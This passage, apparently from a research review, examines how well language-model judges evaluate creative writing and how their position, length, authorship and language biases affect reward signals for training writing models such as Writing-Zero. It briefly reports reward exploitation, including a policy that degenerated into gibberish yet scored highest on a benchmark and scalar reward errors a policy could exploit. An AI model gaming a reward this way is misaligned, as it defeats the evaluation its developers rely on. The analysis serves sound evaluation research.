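The models in both benchmarks are now old, and newer judges might do better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) tests more recent ones, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, covers research reports, surveys, medical reviews and other long documents. The creative writing part consists of 526 English and Chinese pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is averaged over the two orders.

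With a plain instruction, the eight judges scored between 51% and 64% on creative writing. Adding a list of criteria made little difference to most of them, although it raised GPT-5.2 from 53% to 57%. The average over all judges and both instructions was 57.8%. The same criteria helped far more on one set of research reports, raising average accuracy from 55% to 71%. Criteria probably work better there because they describe things a judge can check, such as whether the report covers the question.

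Chen and colleagues also counted how often a judge contradicted itself when the two texts changed places. This makes it possible to estimate how good the judge is on the remaining pairs. A judge that contradicts itself is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on those pairs. If it contradicts itself on a share d of pairs and is right on a share c of the rest, then

accuracy = d/2 + (1 − d) × c.

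The last column of the table gives c, on the assumption that the judge always named a winner.

| Judge, plain instruction | Accuracy | Contradicted itself | Accuracy on consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 62% | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
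| Kimi K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |

Kimi K2.6 gave the most consistent verdicts when the order of the texts was swapped, but it was one of the less accurate judges. It disagreed with the annotators in both orders on about 39% of all pairs, and swapping the texts would not reveal those errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave contradictory verdicts on most pairs, but when it chose the same text in both orders, it usually agreed with the annotators. A training method such as PPR-GDE, which drops pairs with contradictory verdicts, would discard 62% of the pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and get a fairly good signal from the rest. With Kimi K2.6, it would keep almost all the pairs, including most of those the model misjudged.

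The standard error of each accuracy score is about 2 points, so the order of the middle judges could easily change. The test included no Claude or Gemini model, and the developers of several of these judges have since released newer versions. Still, the results don't show that judging fiction became easy between the 2025 and 2026 models. GPT-5.2 was no better than the older average, and Qwen3-32B, the smaller of the two Qwen models, scored highest.

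### Creativity as the only criterion

The general studies compare texts on overall quality. If judges assess creativity more accurately than overall quality, a separate call to assess creativity could improve the reward.

Cao, Wang and colleagues compared language models' judgements with human ratings on more than 3,000 pairs of texts, mostly in Chinese, including poems, lyrics, prose, jokes and ordinary answers to questions. Thirty people rated the creativity of each text on a four-point scale. The text with the higher average rating won if the difference was more than 0.3, and the pair was a tie if the difference was less than 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched these outcomes on 74.0% of pairs, o3 on 72.5%, GPT-4o on 64.2% and DeepSeek-R1 on 54.7%.

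The team's own judge, trained on pairs with automatic labels, reached 76.2%. The labels rested on the assumptions that stronger models write more creatively than weaker ones and that a model writes more creatively when asked to. In a check with three annotators, the first assumption held for 87% of pairs and the second for 81%. These rough labels were enough to train a judge that slightly outperformed much larger models, as on LitBench.

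These scores are much better than those on WritingPreferenceBench, and o3, which scored below chance there, is one of the best judges here. But the task was easier. The researchers left out pairs with a small but real difference, and they added answers written with and without a request for creativity, which increased the contrast within pairs. Averaging 30 human ratings also removes most of their noise. Judges did best on a set of jokes and clearly worse on lyrics and classical poetry. A policy's eight attempts at one story would probably be more like the pairs the researchers left out.

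*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* reached a more negative conclusion when plots were marked separately. The researchers labelled 150 film plots by people as creative and 150 by language models as uncreative, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet mark each plot from 1 to 5. When they counted a plot as creative only if it earned at least 4 for both logic and originality, the judge's results matched the labels 51% of the time.

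That figure reflects the cut-off more than the judge. Only 3 of the 300 plots passed, all written by people. The judge's average mark was 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the machine plots. If the marks were roughly bell-shaped, with the spread the paper reports, a random human plot would outscore a random machine plot about 76% of the time. The judge may therefore have ranked the plots fairly well even though it failed completely at the cut-off, and GRPO needs only the ranking. The labels weaken both figures, because a dull human plot still counts as creative. Graduate students compared 30 random pairs from each of the paper's three datasets, which also cover problem-solving and research ideas, and picked the text labelled creative only 73% of the time.

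### Ranking models and ranking stories

Many studies that find judges reliable check whether a judge ranks models in the same order as people do. Judges often do well on this test, but a judge can pass it and still be wrong about a large share of individual stories.

Suppose that readers prefer model A's story to model B's on 60% of prompts. A judge agrees with the readers on 65% of pairs, and its errors don't favour either model. It will then prefer model A on

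0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53%

of prompts. That is a small lead, but after about 1,100 prompts it is two standard errors above 50%, and the judge will usually rank the two models correctly. It is still wrong about 35% of the stories. If readers prefer A on only 52% of prompts, the judge's figure falls to 50.6%, and reaching the same confidence takes nearly 28,000 prompts.

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found that every judge's correlation with human rankings was low when the models being compared had similar ability, though their tests were not specific to fiction. This was true even of judges that did well in the usual tests, which include very strong and very weak models that are easy to put in order. They also found that a judge that compares every text with one fixed reference ranks models well only within a certain range of ability. This is another reason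 for caution about fixed references in training, where the policy may improve beyond that range.

The same problem arises in search engine research, where language models now label which documents are relevant to a query. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that a judge can agree with people on the ranking of search systems but disagree on individual documents. It recommends checking every label as well as the final ranking.

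The relevant figure for training is agreement on individual stories, because GRPO only compares texts by one policy. A judge that ranks models well may still make systematic errors. For example, it can rank GPT-4 above a much weaker model for good reasons and still prefer the more ornate of two stories by GPT-4.

### Public rankings by people and by judges

Public rankings of models for creative writing show how the choice of readers, prompts and criteria affects the result.

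| Ranking | Who decides | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, creative writing | members of the public | two replies to the voter's own prompt |
| EQ-Bench | a language model | responses to a set of writing prompts |
| Hemingway-bench | writers working for Surge AI | two replies to everyday or demanding writing prompts |

The creative writing category of Chatbot Arena uses ordinary votes from the site. The site had more than 2 million prompts, so a language model decides which belong in the category. *Chatbot Arena Categories*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues, lists the criteria, such as a need for imagination or emotional expression. The category includes jokes, explanations of memes and philosophical questions as well as stories, and one of the example prompts is "what is the true motive of life?" Compared with labels from another model, the classifier found nearly all the creative prompts,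 but about a third of the prompts it called creative were not creative by those labels. A model's rank in this category therefore only partly reflects how well it writes fiction.

The ranking measures something different from general ability. When Li and colleagues published it, o1-mini did well on mathematics but poorly on creative writing, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did well on creative writing but poorly on coding. But the differences between categories were fairly small, and most models that were popular overall were also popular for creative writing.

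Surge AI argues that Arena voters often decide within seconds and reward confident prose and attractive formatting. In its example story, a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair, a mistake that a quick reader will miss. The argument is plausible and fits the low agreement among general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Averaging thousands of votes can cancel out individual carelessness, but it doesn't remove a liking for good formatting that voters share.

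Surge built Hemingway-bench as an alternative. Professional screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons, and placed Gemini 3 Flash first, Gemini 3 Pro second and Claude Opus 4.5 third. The prompts include business documents and emails to landlords as well as bedtime stories, so this isn't purely a ranking of fiction either. The writers all came from Surge's platform. They probably read more carefully than Arena voters, but they may share tastes that other readers don't.

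Surge, which sells human evaluation, reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". The company gives no sample size, and "as little as" suggests this was the worst of several results. If the judge and the writers each chose between two texts, with no ties allowed, 43% would mean the judge usually preferred the text the writers rejected. The other evidence makes such a result believable for some kinds of text, but this figure alone can't establish it for EQ-Bench as a whole.

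Surge's criticism also concerns an older judge based on Claude 3.7, while EQ-Bench's sample pages now name GLM-5.3. The judge marks each text on 22 qualities, including purple prose, overwrought writing, telling instead of showing, and overly positive endings. A writing teacher might make some of the same comments. For example, it criticised a romance by GPT-4.1 mini for stating the heroine's conflict instead of showing it in her behaviour, and for an ending that was too neat. A judge with these criteria would probably notice that the second ladder story explains too much.

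A judge may notice a fault in a story and still prefer that story overall. In Surge's example of an overwritten story, the older judge preferred the plainer story on two of nine criteria, avoiding verbosity and avoiding poetic overload. It preferred the overwritten story by a larger margin on each of the other seven, including coherence, although one of the expert writers thought the overwritten story's final paragraph read like gibberish. A reward that added up the nine criteria would have reinforced the overwriting even though the judge had detected it.

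## Systematic preferences of judges: position, length and origin

The two stories in Surge's example differed in many ways besides how ornate they were, so the example doesn't establish that the judge favors ornate prose in general. A controlled test changes one feature, such as the order or length of the texts, and keeps everything else as constant as possible. If the verdicts then shift in one direction, that feature is the likely cause.

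Few researchers have tested for these preferences using fiction. Most have used summaries, school essays or answers to questions. A preference that is plainly an error when judging those texts may be partly justified when judging stories, or vice versa.

| Preference | Evidence from creative writing | Evidence from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Position | contradictory verdicts on swapped pairs; a clear direction in lists of humorous texts | summaries, school texts, answers to questions |
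| Length | a scalar reward model that learned it from readers' votes | summaries, mathematics answers, problem-solving plans |
| Machine-written text | one judge's marks on 200 short stories | weak links between reward and model style in chatbot answers |
| Ornate style | single examples | chatbot answers rewritten to sound more elaborate |
| English over other languages | none | multiple-choice questions |

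### The order of the texts

Position bias is easier to test than length or origin bias, because swapping the order of two texts can't change which one is better. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three small or cheap judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 25%, 44% and 76% of 1,120 pairs of answers when the order was swapped.

A judge that guessed would contradict itself on half of all pairs when the texts swap places, so a contradiction alone doesn't prove bias. But guesses would favour the first and second places equally often, so the direction of the contradictions is better evidence of bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this direction on 1,200 pairs of summaries of science articles from the Guardian newspaper. The summaries in each pair were almost equally long,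 and ties were not allowed. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge chose the same place twice.

| Judge | Article above: first / second place | Article below: first / second place |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% / 1% | 7% / 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% / 12% | 8% / 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% / 17% | 10% / 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% / 6% | 11% / 12% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 is clearly biased, but the direction of the bias depends on the layout. In seven of the eight cases, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. When the article is below the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b's contradictions are nearly balanced and could be mostly chance.

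The direction of position bias can also change with the kind of text. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) used six judges to compare school reading texts for ease of understanding and student essays for quality. When GPT-5.4-mini gave contradictory verdicts on a pair, it favoured the first text 97% of the time for the reading texts and 3% for the essays. A fixed correction based on one set would make the verdicts on the other worse.

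A judge's position bias on summaries does not predict how consistently it will judge stories. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a separate position effect for each judge on a set of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second text. Of the 908 pairs on which the order affected its verdict, it chose the second text in both orders on 794 and the first text in both orders on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position effect on the summaries, but it contradicted itself on 62% of the creative writing pairs in LongJudgeBench.

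Rerunning a judge with the candidates in the same order won't reveal these preferences. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for edited videos, found that Gemini 3 Pro repeated 83% to 87% of its verdicts when the order stayed the same, but reversing the order changed the win rates sharply.

Order also affects judges that give marks or rankings instead of comparing pairs. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when a judge marks a single text, the mark depends on the order in which the instruction lists the possible scores and on the order of the criteria. The effect can be worse in rankings. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) had judges rank texts written at five levels of humour, shown in random order. Llama 70B put the text shown first in last place in 39% of 75 lists, and Qwen 72B did so in 67%, compared with 20% expected by chance.

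### What averaging the two orders leaves behind

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model shows what this does. Let d be story A's lead over story B, and let b be a bonus that the judge gives to whichever story comes first. The judge then prefers A with probability

sigmoid(d + b) if A comes first, and sigmoid(d − b) if A comes second.

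If the stories are equally good, A gains as much from coming first as it loses from coming second, so both stories have the same expected score however large b is. Position then has no effect on average, but many pairs no longer have a winner.

| A's lead, d | Contradictions with no bias | Contradictions with b = 2 | A's share of the decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 79% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 71% | 88% |
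| 3 | 9% | 27% | over 99% |

The last column is the same with and without the bias because A's chance of winning in both orders is e^(2d) times B's for any b. So if the two calls are independent, position bias reduces the number of decided pairs but doesn't make the remaining verdicts less accurate. Most of the lost pairs are close ones.

Brocai and Becker found that, on the reading texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, kept only 22% of its verdicts overall. Even so, the ranking from its averaged results correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%. Brocai and Becker conclude that contradictions on close pairs do little harm.

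That conclusion is fair for ranking 200 varied texts, where the easy pairs settle most of the order. But a policy's eight attempts at the same story include few easy pairs. Averaging over both orders still prevents the policy from learning anything false from position, but many of the judge's calls produce ties, which give the policy no training signal.

In the summary experiment, letting the judge declare a tie, by itself, raised the rate of disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. Zarei and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever the two orders gave different results, including a tie in one and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever declared a tie, but with the article above the summaries, its disagreement rate still rose from 53% to 70%, so offering the option changed its other choices.

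In a more elaborate procedure, the judge assessed four criteria separately, wrote an analysis of both summaries for each criterion before choosing, and could declare a tie. This reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with separate criteria alone. But the judges called 51% to 67% of the comparisons a tie in both orders, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. At that rate, the four pairs in a PPR-GDE group would yield about one usable comparison at best. These summaries were unusually alike, so stories might yield more.

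Passing the swap test, which repeats a comparison with the two texts in reverse order, is weak evidence that a judge is right. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a judge's preference on creative quality stayed the same after the swap in 83% of cases but matched a human reviewer's in only 40%. The study used 30 pairs with one reviewer each, so both figures are rough, but the gap between them is large.

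### Length that adds something and length that doesn't

Length is harder to isolate because adding words usually adds content. Zarei and colleagues had judges compare summaries before and after evening out their lengths. Among the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. A program then counted the words in each draft and sent it back for revision until it was within 10% of a target. This reduced the average gap to about one word, and the longer summary won 57%.

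The drop shows that a word limit works, but the judges may not have been rewarding padding. The longer drafts had room for more facts, and the revisions may have removed facts along with words.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a case where longer answers got higher marks but the judges were not rewarding length itself. Six judges marked answers against a list of required points, and among answers to the same question, the longer ones got clearly higher marks, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But half of the answer sheets came from a model that wrote about 230 characters per answer and half from one that wrote about 520, and their average marks were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868. Longer answers to the same question did better because they covered more of the required points.

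This explanation is less reassuring for fiction, which has no list of required points. If a judge preferred the longer ladder story because it covers more, the policy would still learn to write longer stories, even though the judge was not rewarding length itself.

A fair test of length bias in fiction would need two longer versions of each story. One would add only words, turning "She leaned the ladder against the wall" into "She carefully took the ladder and leaned it up against the side of the wall". The other would add a scene that readers, in a separate test, had judged an improvement. A good judge would prefer the original to the padded version, but prefer the version with the new scene to the original. The existing evidence from fiction is much less direct. Without the length filter, LitBench's scalar reward model learned a preference for longer stories from human voters, some of whom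 may have had good reasons for it.

Length is easier to separate from quality in mathematics, because a correct answer stays correct however long it gets. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five scalar reward models a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 words and a padded correct one of about 477 words. A model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often with and without the padding. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance on answers of normal length, but it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

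We can no longer safely assume that reward models prefer long texts. A policy trained on one of the newer models might write stories that are too short.

### Remedies for length

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models from the inside. A scalar reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from it. The researchers averaged these lists for padded answers and for concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents padding. They then removed that component from every new text before scoring it:

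h_new = h − (p · h) p

In a test of the method, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers. On general chat prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct answers picked rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method therefore removes most of the bias without reducing accuracy, at least where accuracy is easy to check. In fiction, the same subtraction might also remove credit for a well-developed scene. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't usually provide for the judges they sell.

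Asking the judge to value conciseness is much simpler, but the evidence for it is poor. The judges in the Arena-Hard factor analysis almost ignored conciseness, and PPR-GDE's example reply was long despite such an instruction. Neither study compared the same judge with and without the instruction, so the instruction may have helped a little. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a review of such research, reports that judges often apply their own understanding of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt.

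More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had judges mark plans for solving imaginary future problems on how fully the writer had developed them. All four methods that had the judge reason in steps or fill in a table strengthened the link between length and marks, though one did so by less than 1%. The link weakened by about 6% when one model extracted evidence from the plan and a second model marked the evidence without seeing the plan. Some link is legitimate here, because a fully developed plan takes more words.

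Their method also greatly improved agreement with human markers, but it would be a strange way to judge a story. The first model might extract a woman, a ladder and eight newspapers from the shorter ladder story. The second would then have to judge the ending without reading the sentence that produces its effect.

Counting words with a program avoids these difficulties. Asking a model for a certain length is not enough. The models that wrote the Guardian summaries met their target on the first attempt between 7% and 60% of the time, though repeated counting and revision almost always worked. Researchers could compare only stories of similar length, which would keep stories from winning through padding but would also keep the policy from learning when a story should be longer.

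### Human stories and machine stories

The most striking result on fiction, from the August 2026 study by Tutone and colleagues, concerns who wrote the text. The study used 200 stories, half from Reddit and half by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The 115 human readers and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, marked each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who wrote it. The judge marked each quality in a separate call. The table gives the average marks for six of the qualities.

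| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

The readers' marks differed significantly on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the machine stories. The judge's marks favoured the machine stories significantly on all 11 qualities. The judge gave every machine story full marks on creativity and five other qualities, including originality, even though five different models had written the stories.

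Readers may still have seen a difference on the other nine qualities. The study had only 441 human ratings, about two per story, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 0.2. The readers' averages also lean towards the machine stories on ten of the 11 qualities. The judge may be partly right about the direction of the difference but far too confident in it.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The human and machine stories answered different prompts. The human stories were a random sample from a public forum, so many were probably unpolished. Most readers were Italian and could read the stories in translation. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories and may have removed awkward phrasing that the judge saw in the original.

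### Own text, familiar wording or polish

Tutone and colleagues describe the result as self-preference, but Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories, so self-preference in the strict sense of a model favouring its own text can't explain the marks.

Other evidence for strict self-preference is also weaker than it first appears. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for it without using prose. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a setting, from a list of 200. The same models then marked all 300 selections without knowing whose they were. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average marks, by 1.09 points on a 7-point scale in Kimi K2.6's case. But nearly all the other judges also gave Kimi's selections high marks. The average advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers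 adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same marks.

This is good evidence that judges don't favour their own choice of story material. It can't rule out a preference for their own prose, because they weren't shown any.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues described selections of equal quality either as the judge's own or as the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on average, whether or not the label was true. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 556 people and 13 models literary passages by Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with true labels, false labels or none. Both groups favoured passages labelled as human, and the models did so more strongly. Hiding the author from the judge prevents this bias.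 The judge of the short stories saw no labels, so its preference must come from something in the texts.

One candidate is familiar wording. Perplexity measures how unexpected the words of a text are to a language model, so predictable prose has a low perplexity. In the story study, the judge's marks fell as perplexity rose on all 11 qualities, even originality and novelty, where one might expect the reverse. The pattern was similar among the human stories alone, where the author's origin can't explain it. Readers also gave slightly lower marks to less predictable stories, so the judge may be exaggerating a taste that people share. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the judge or a smaller Llama model supplied the perplexity figures.)

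Scalar reward models show a weaker form of this preference. Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely each of 4,800 chatbot responses was under one language model than under a group of others, and compared this with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. They doubt that a single subtraction could remove this effect, because style is too closely tied to content.

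The other possible explanation is that the machine stories were more polished. Work by Chakrabarty and colleagues suggests a way to test this. A commercial detector identified 97% of their excerpts from models given only instructions as machine-written, but only 3% of those from models fine-tuned on an author's books. The trained writers preferred human prose to the instructed excerpts but not to the fine-tuned ones, so they found the more recognisable machine prose worse. If a judge ranked the instructed excerpts above the fine-tuned ones, it would be hard to attribute its choice to quality.

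A fuller experiment would start with human and machine stories written to the same prompts. A copy-editor would correct only the grammar and punctuation in one set of copies of the human stories. A language model would reword a second set sentence by sentence without changing the events. If the judge prefers machine stories because of their polish, it should rate the copy-edited stories about as highly as the machine stories, and readers should also like them more than the originals. If it prefers them because of their familiar wording, it should rate the reworded stories above the originals even where readers see no improvement. Using judges and writing models from several companies would show whether each judge especially favours its own model's prose.

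In a Persian study from the same month, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026, *CLIN*) had seven model judges and five people mark 100 short literary texts by people and 100 by GPT-3.5-Turbo, many only a sentence long. The study is relevant to training, but it doesn't settle the question because it measured how well the judges' marks matched the human marks within each group, not which group the judges favoured.

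| Quality | Correlation on human texts | Correlation on machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

These figures neither confirm nor contradict the Italian result, because a judge could favour neither group and still produce them. They suggest that judges are worse at telling a creative machine text from a dull one, the comparison that training requires. However, the machine texts came from an old model and may have differed less from one another.

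A judge's preference for machine-written text over human text can't directly affect comparisons within a GRPO group, because the policy wrote every text in the group. It matters if the judge compares each text with a human-written reference, because nearly all the policy's texts could then win. A preference for familiar wording is more of a concern because it can affect comparisons within a group, where some stories are always more predictable than others.

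### Ornate prose

The evidence that judges like ornate prose consists mainly of examples, such as Surge's overwritten story. In the nearest controlled test, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote chatbot answers, which differs from adding metaphors to a story. The trained writers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues compared whole excerpts, and no one varied the imagery alone.

Readers' tastes complicate the matter further. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), people compared human and machine stories and found the machine story more enjoyable in 67% of the ratings. They also judged which story was kitschier, using four definitions of kitsch. Among people whose definition concerned fluency, those who found the machine story kitschier were more likely to enjoy the machine story (80%) than those who found the human story kitschier (52%). Among people who took kitsch to mean bad art, the corresponding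 figures were 29% and 91%.

If judges do favour ornate or sentimental prose, many readers may too, so whether this is a bias depends on whose taste the reward should represent. Researchers could measure the strength of this preference by writing versions of one story with two, six and twelve metaphors but the same events and length, then showing them to the judge, trained writers and general readers. They could do the same with clichés. The judge is biased relative to a group if it keeps rewarding extra metaphors beyond the number that group prefers.

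### English and other languages

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested language bias under controlled conditions, though only on multiple-choice questions. It used professional translations of the same 11,478 questions into 14 languages. Seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. The correct answer was sometimes in English and sometimes in the other language, so a judge that ignored language should have been equally accurate in both cases. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, which means they favoured English answers. When the question was in the other language, some judges still preferred English and others preferred the language of the question.

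The prompt told the judges not to consider the language of the answers. They showed a language bias anyway, which is another reason to doubt that an instruction can remove a preference, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test the judges without the instruction. Reversing the order of the answers doesn't remove this bias either, because the English answer is still in English.

A preference for familiar wording, measured by perplexity, explains only part of this bias. Perplexity had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judges' preferences, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the text's language as a predictor improved the prediction further, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. The judges' preferences between stories by people and stories by machines might also need a second explanation.

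In training, stories written to one prompt will usually be in the same language, so a preference for English won't favour one story over another unless the policy starts to mix languages. Differences in the judges' accuracy between languages matter more. In the same study, when both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges' accuracy was close to chance. If that holds for fiction, a policy that writes in Yoruba would get a much noisier reward than one that writes in English.

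## Training experiments with judged comparisons

A noisy reward can still improve a policy. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a writing model using a judge that picked the preferred text in only 57.5% of creative writing pairs. The policy improved a great deal on the team's own test, and by more than a policy trained with a more accurate scalar reward model. It is harder to establish how much of that improvement readers would notice, as in most experiments of this kind.

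### The judge in Writing-Zero

The policy and the judge both started as Qwen3-32B-Base, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Most of the data was Chinese.

To collect examples of good judging, Jia and colleagues first used a scalar reward model to narrow 30,000 pairs of texts with a known preference to about 10,000 in which the preferred text scored well and clearly higher than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged 1,000 of these pairs in both orders, writing out its criteria and reasoning each time. It chose the text shown first about 60% of the time. They kept the 500 pairs on which Claude chose correctly in both orders, and fine-tuned the judge on Claude's reasoning.

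The team then trained the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge scored both texts in a pair from 0 to 10, and received a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred text higher and −1 for scoring it lower. The reward was proportionally smaller for a lead of less than two points, so a one-point lead gave 0.5. Training skipped pairs that the judge always got right or always got wrong, because it could learn nothing from them. Eventually more than 95% of all pairs were being skipped, which made training so slow that the team stopped early.

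The "writing principles" in the judge's instruction include four general criteria that apply to every request: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. The judge adds its own criteria for the particular request, so literary qualities such as imagery or tension count only if it includes them. It then gives each criterion a weight and calculates an average score for each text.

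### A random story as the reference

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 texts. The program picks one at random as the reference, and the judge compares the others with it. A text that beats the reference gets 1 and any other text gets −1. Unlike GRPO, this method, called bootstrapped relative policy optimisation, uses these scores directly as advantages, without subtracting the group average or dividing by the standard deviation.

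If ten of the 16 texts beat the reference, those ten get an advantage of 1 and the other six get −1. GRPO would instead give the two groups about 0.77 and −1.29. The direct rule reinforces more texts when the reference is weaker. Since any of the 16 can become the reference, differences in its strength should even out over many prompts.

A very bad reference, such as gibberish, causes more trouble because every other text beats it, and the policy learns only that everything it wrote was good. The program therefore drops a prompt when the results are too one-sided, which for a group of 16 means 13 or more wins, or 3 or fewer.

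The filter has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. With a perfect judge and 16 stories that all differ in quality, a reference near the top or bottom of the group would produce one-sided results, so the program would drop roughly four prompts in ten even though nothing was wrong with them. On the remaining prompts, the reference would always come from the middle of the group, and the best four stories would always beat it. The policy could learn to avoid poor stories and imitate good ones, but it would get no signal about which of the best four was best.

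Jia and colleagues also considered using the best text from an earlier round as the reference, but they rejected this because a fast-improving policy soon produces better texts.

### Writing-Zero's results

The team trained two policies with this method. Writing-Zero started from the base model, and Writing-R1 started from a model that had already learned from examples of reasoning and writing. The team also trained each starting model with a scalar reward model and GRPO.

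| Starting model and reward | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, generative judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Model trained on examples | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Same model, scalar reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Same model, generative judge (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Which reward gives better results depends on the test. On WritingBench, a public benchmark in which a language model marks each text out of 10, both starting models score higher when trained with the scalar reward. On the in-house test, the generative judge gives higher scores. The marks in that test come from another reward model, which the team trained on preferences between earlier answers to the same 211 prompts. The paper reports that these marks agree closely with human judgements but gives no figure.

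There is good reason to distrust WritingBench in one of the two cases. The base model trained on the scalar reward began to write gibberish early in training, yet it got the highest WritingBench score in the table. The other case is less clear, because the paper doesn't report a similar collapse in the model that was first trained on examples.

Human readers compared texts for 166 prompts, but only texts by Writing-R1 and its rivals. They preferred Writing-R1 to its starting model on 47 prompts and the starting model on 13, with 106 ties, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. They preferred Writing-R1 to the model trained on the scalar reward on 28 prompts and the scalar-trained model on 18, with 120 ties. If those two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise in roughly one experiment in six. The human comparisons therefore show that training helped, but they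 give little evidence that training with the generative judge worked better than training with the scalar reward.

Training with the generative judge gave better in-house results than training with the scalar model, even though the judge was less accurate. On creative writing pairs, the judge picked the preferred text 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model. If all their errors were random, a better text's expected reward would be about 0.15 with the judge and 0.29 with the scalar model, so the judge's training signal would be about half as strong. Jia and colleagues favour the explanation that the scalar model's errors, though fewer, were easier for the policy to exploit. But they changed the training algorithm along with the reward, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

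Extra votes helped very little. With eight votes per pair, the judge's accuracy on creative writing rose from 57.5% to 59.2%. A policy trained with two votes per comparison scored 3.86 on the in-house test, compared with 3.84 for one vote.

### References that get harder

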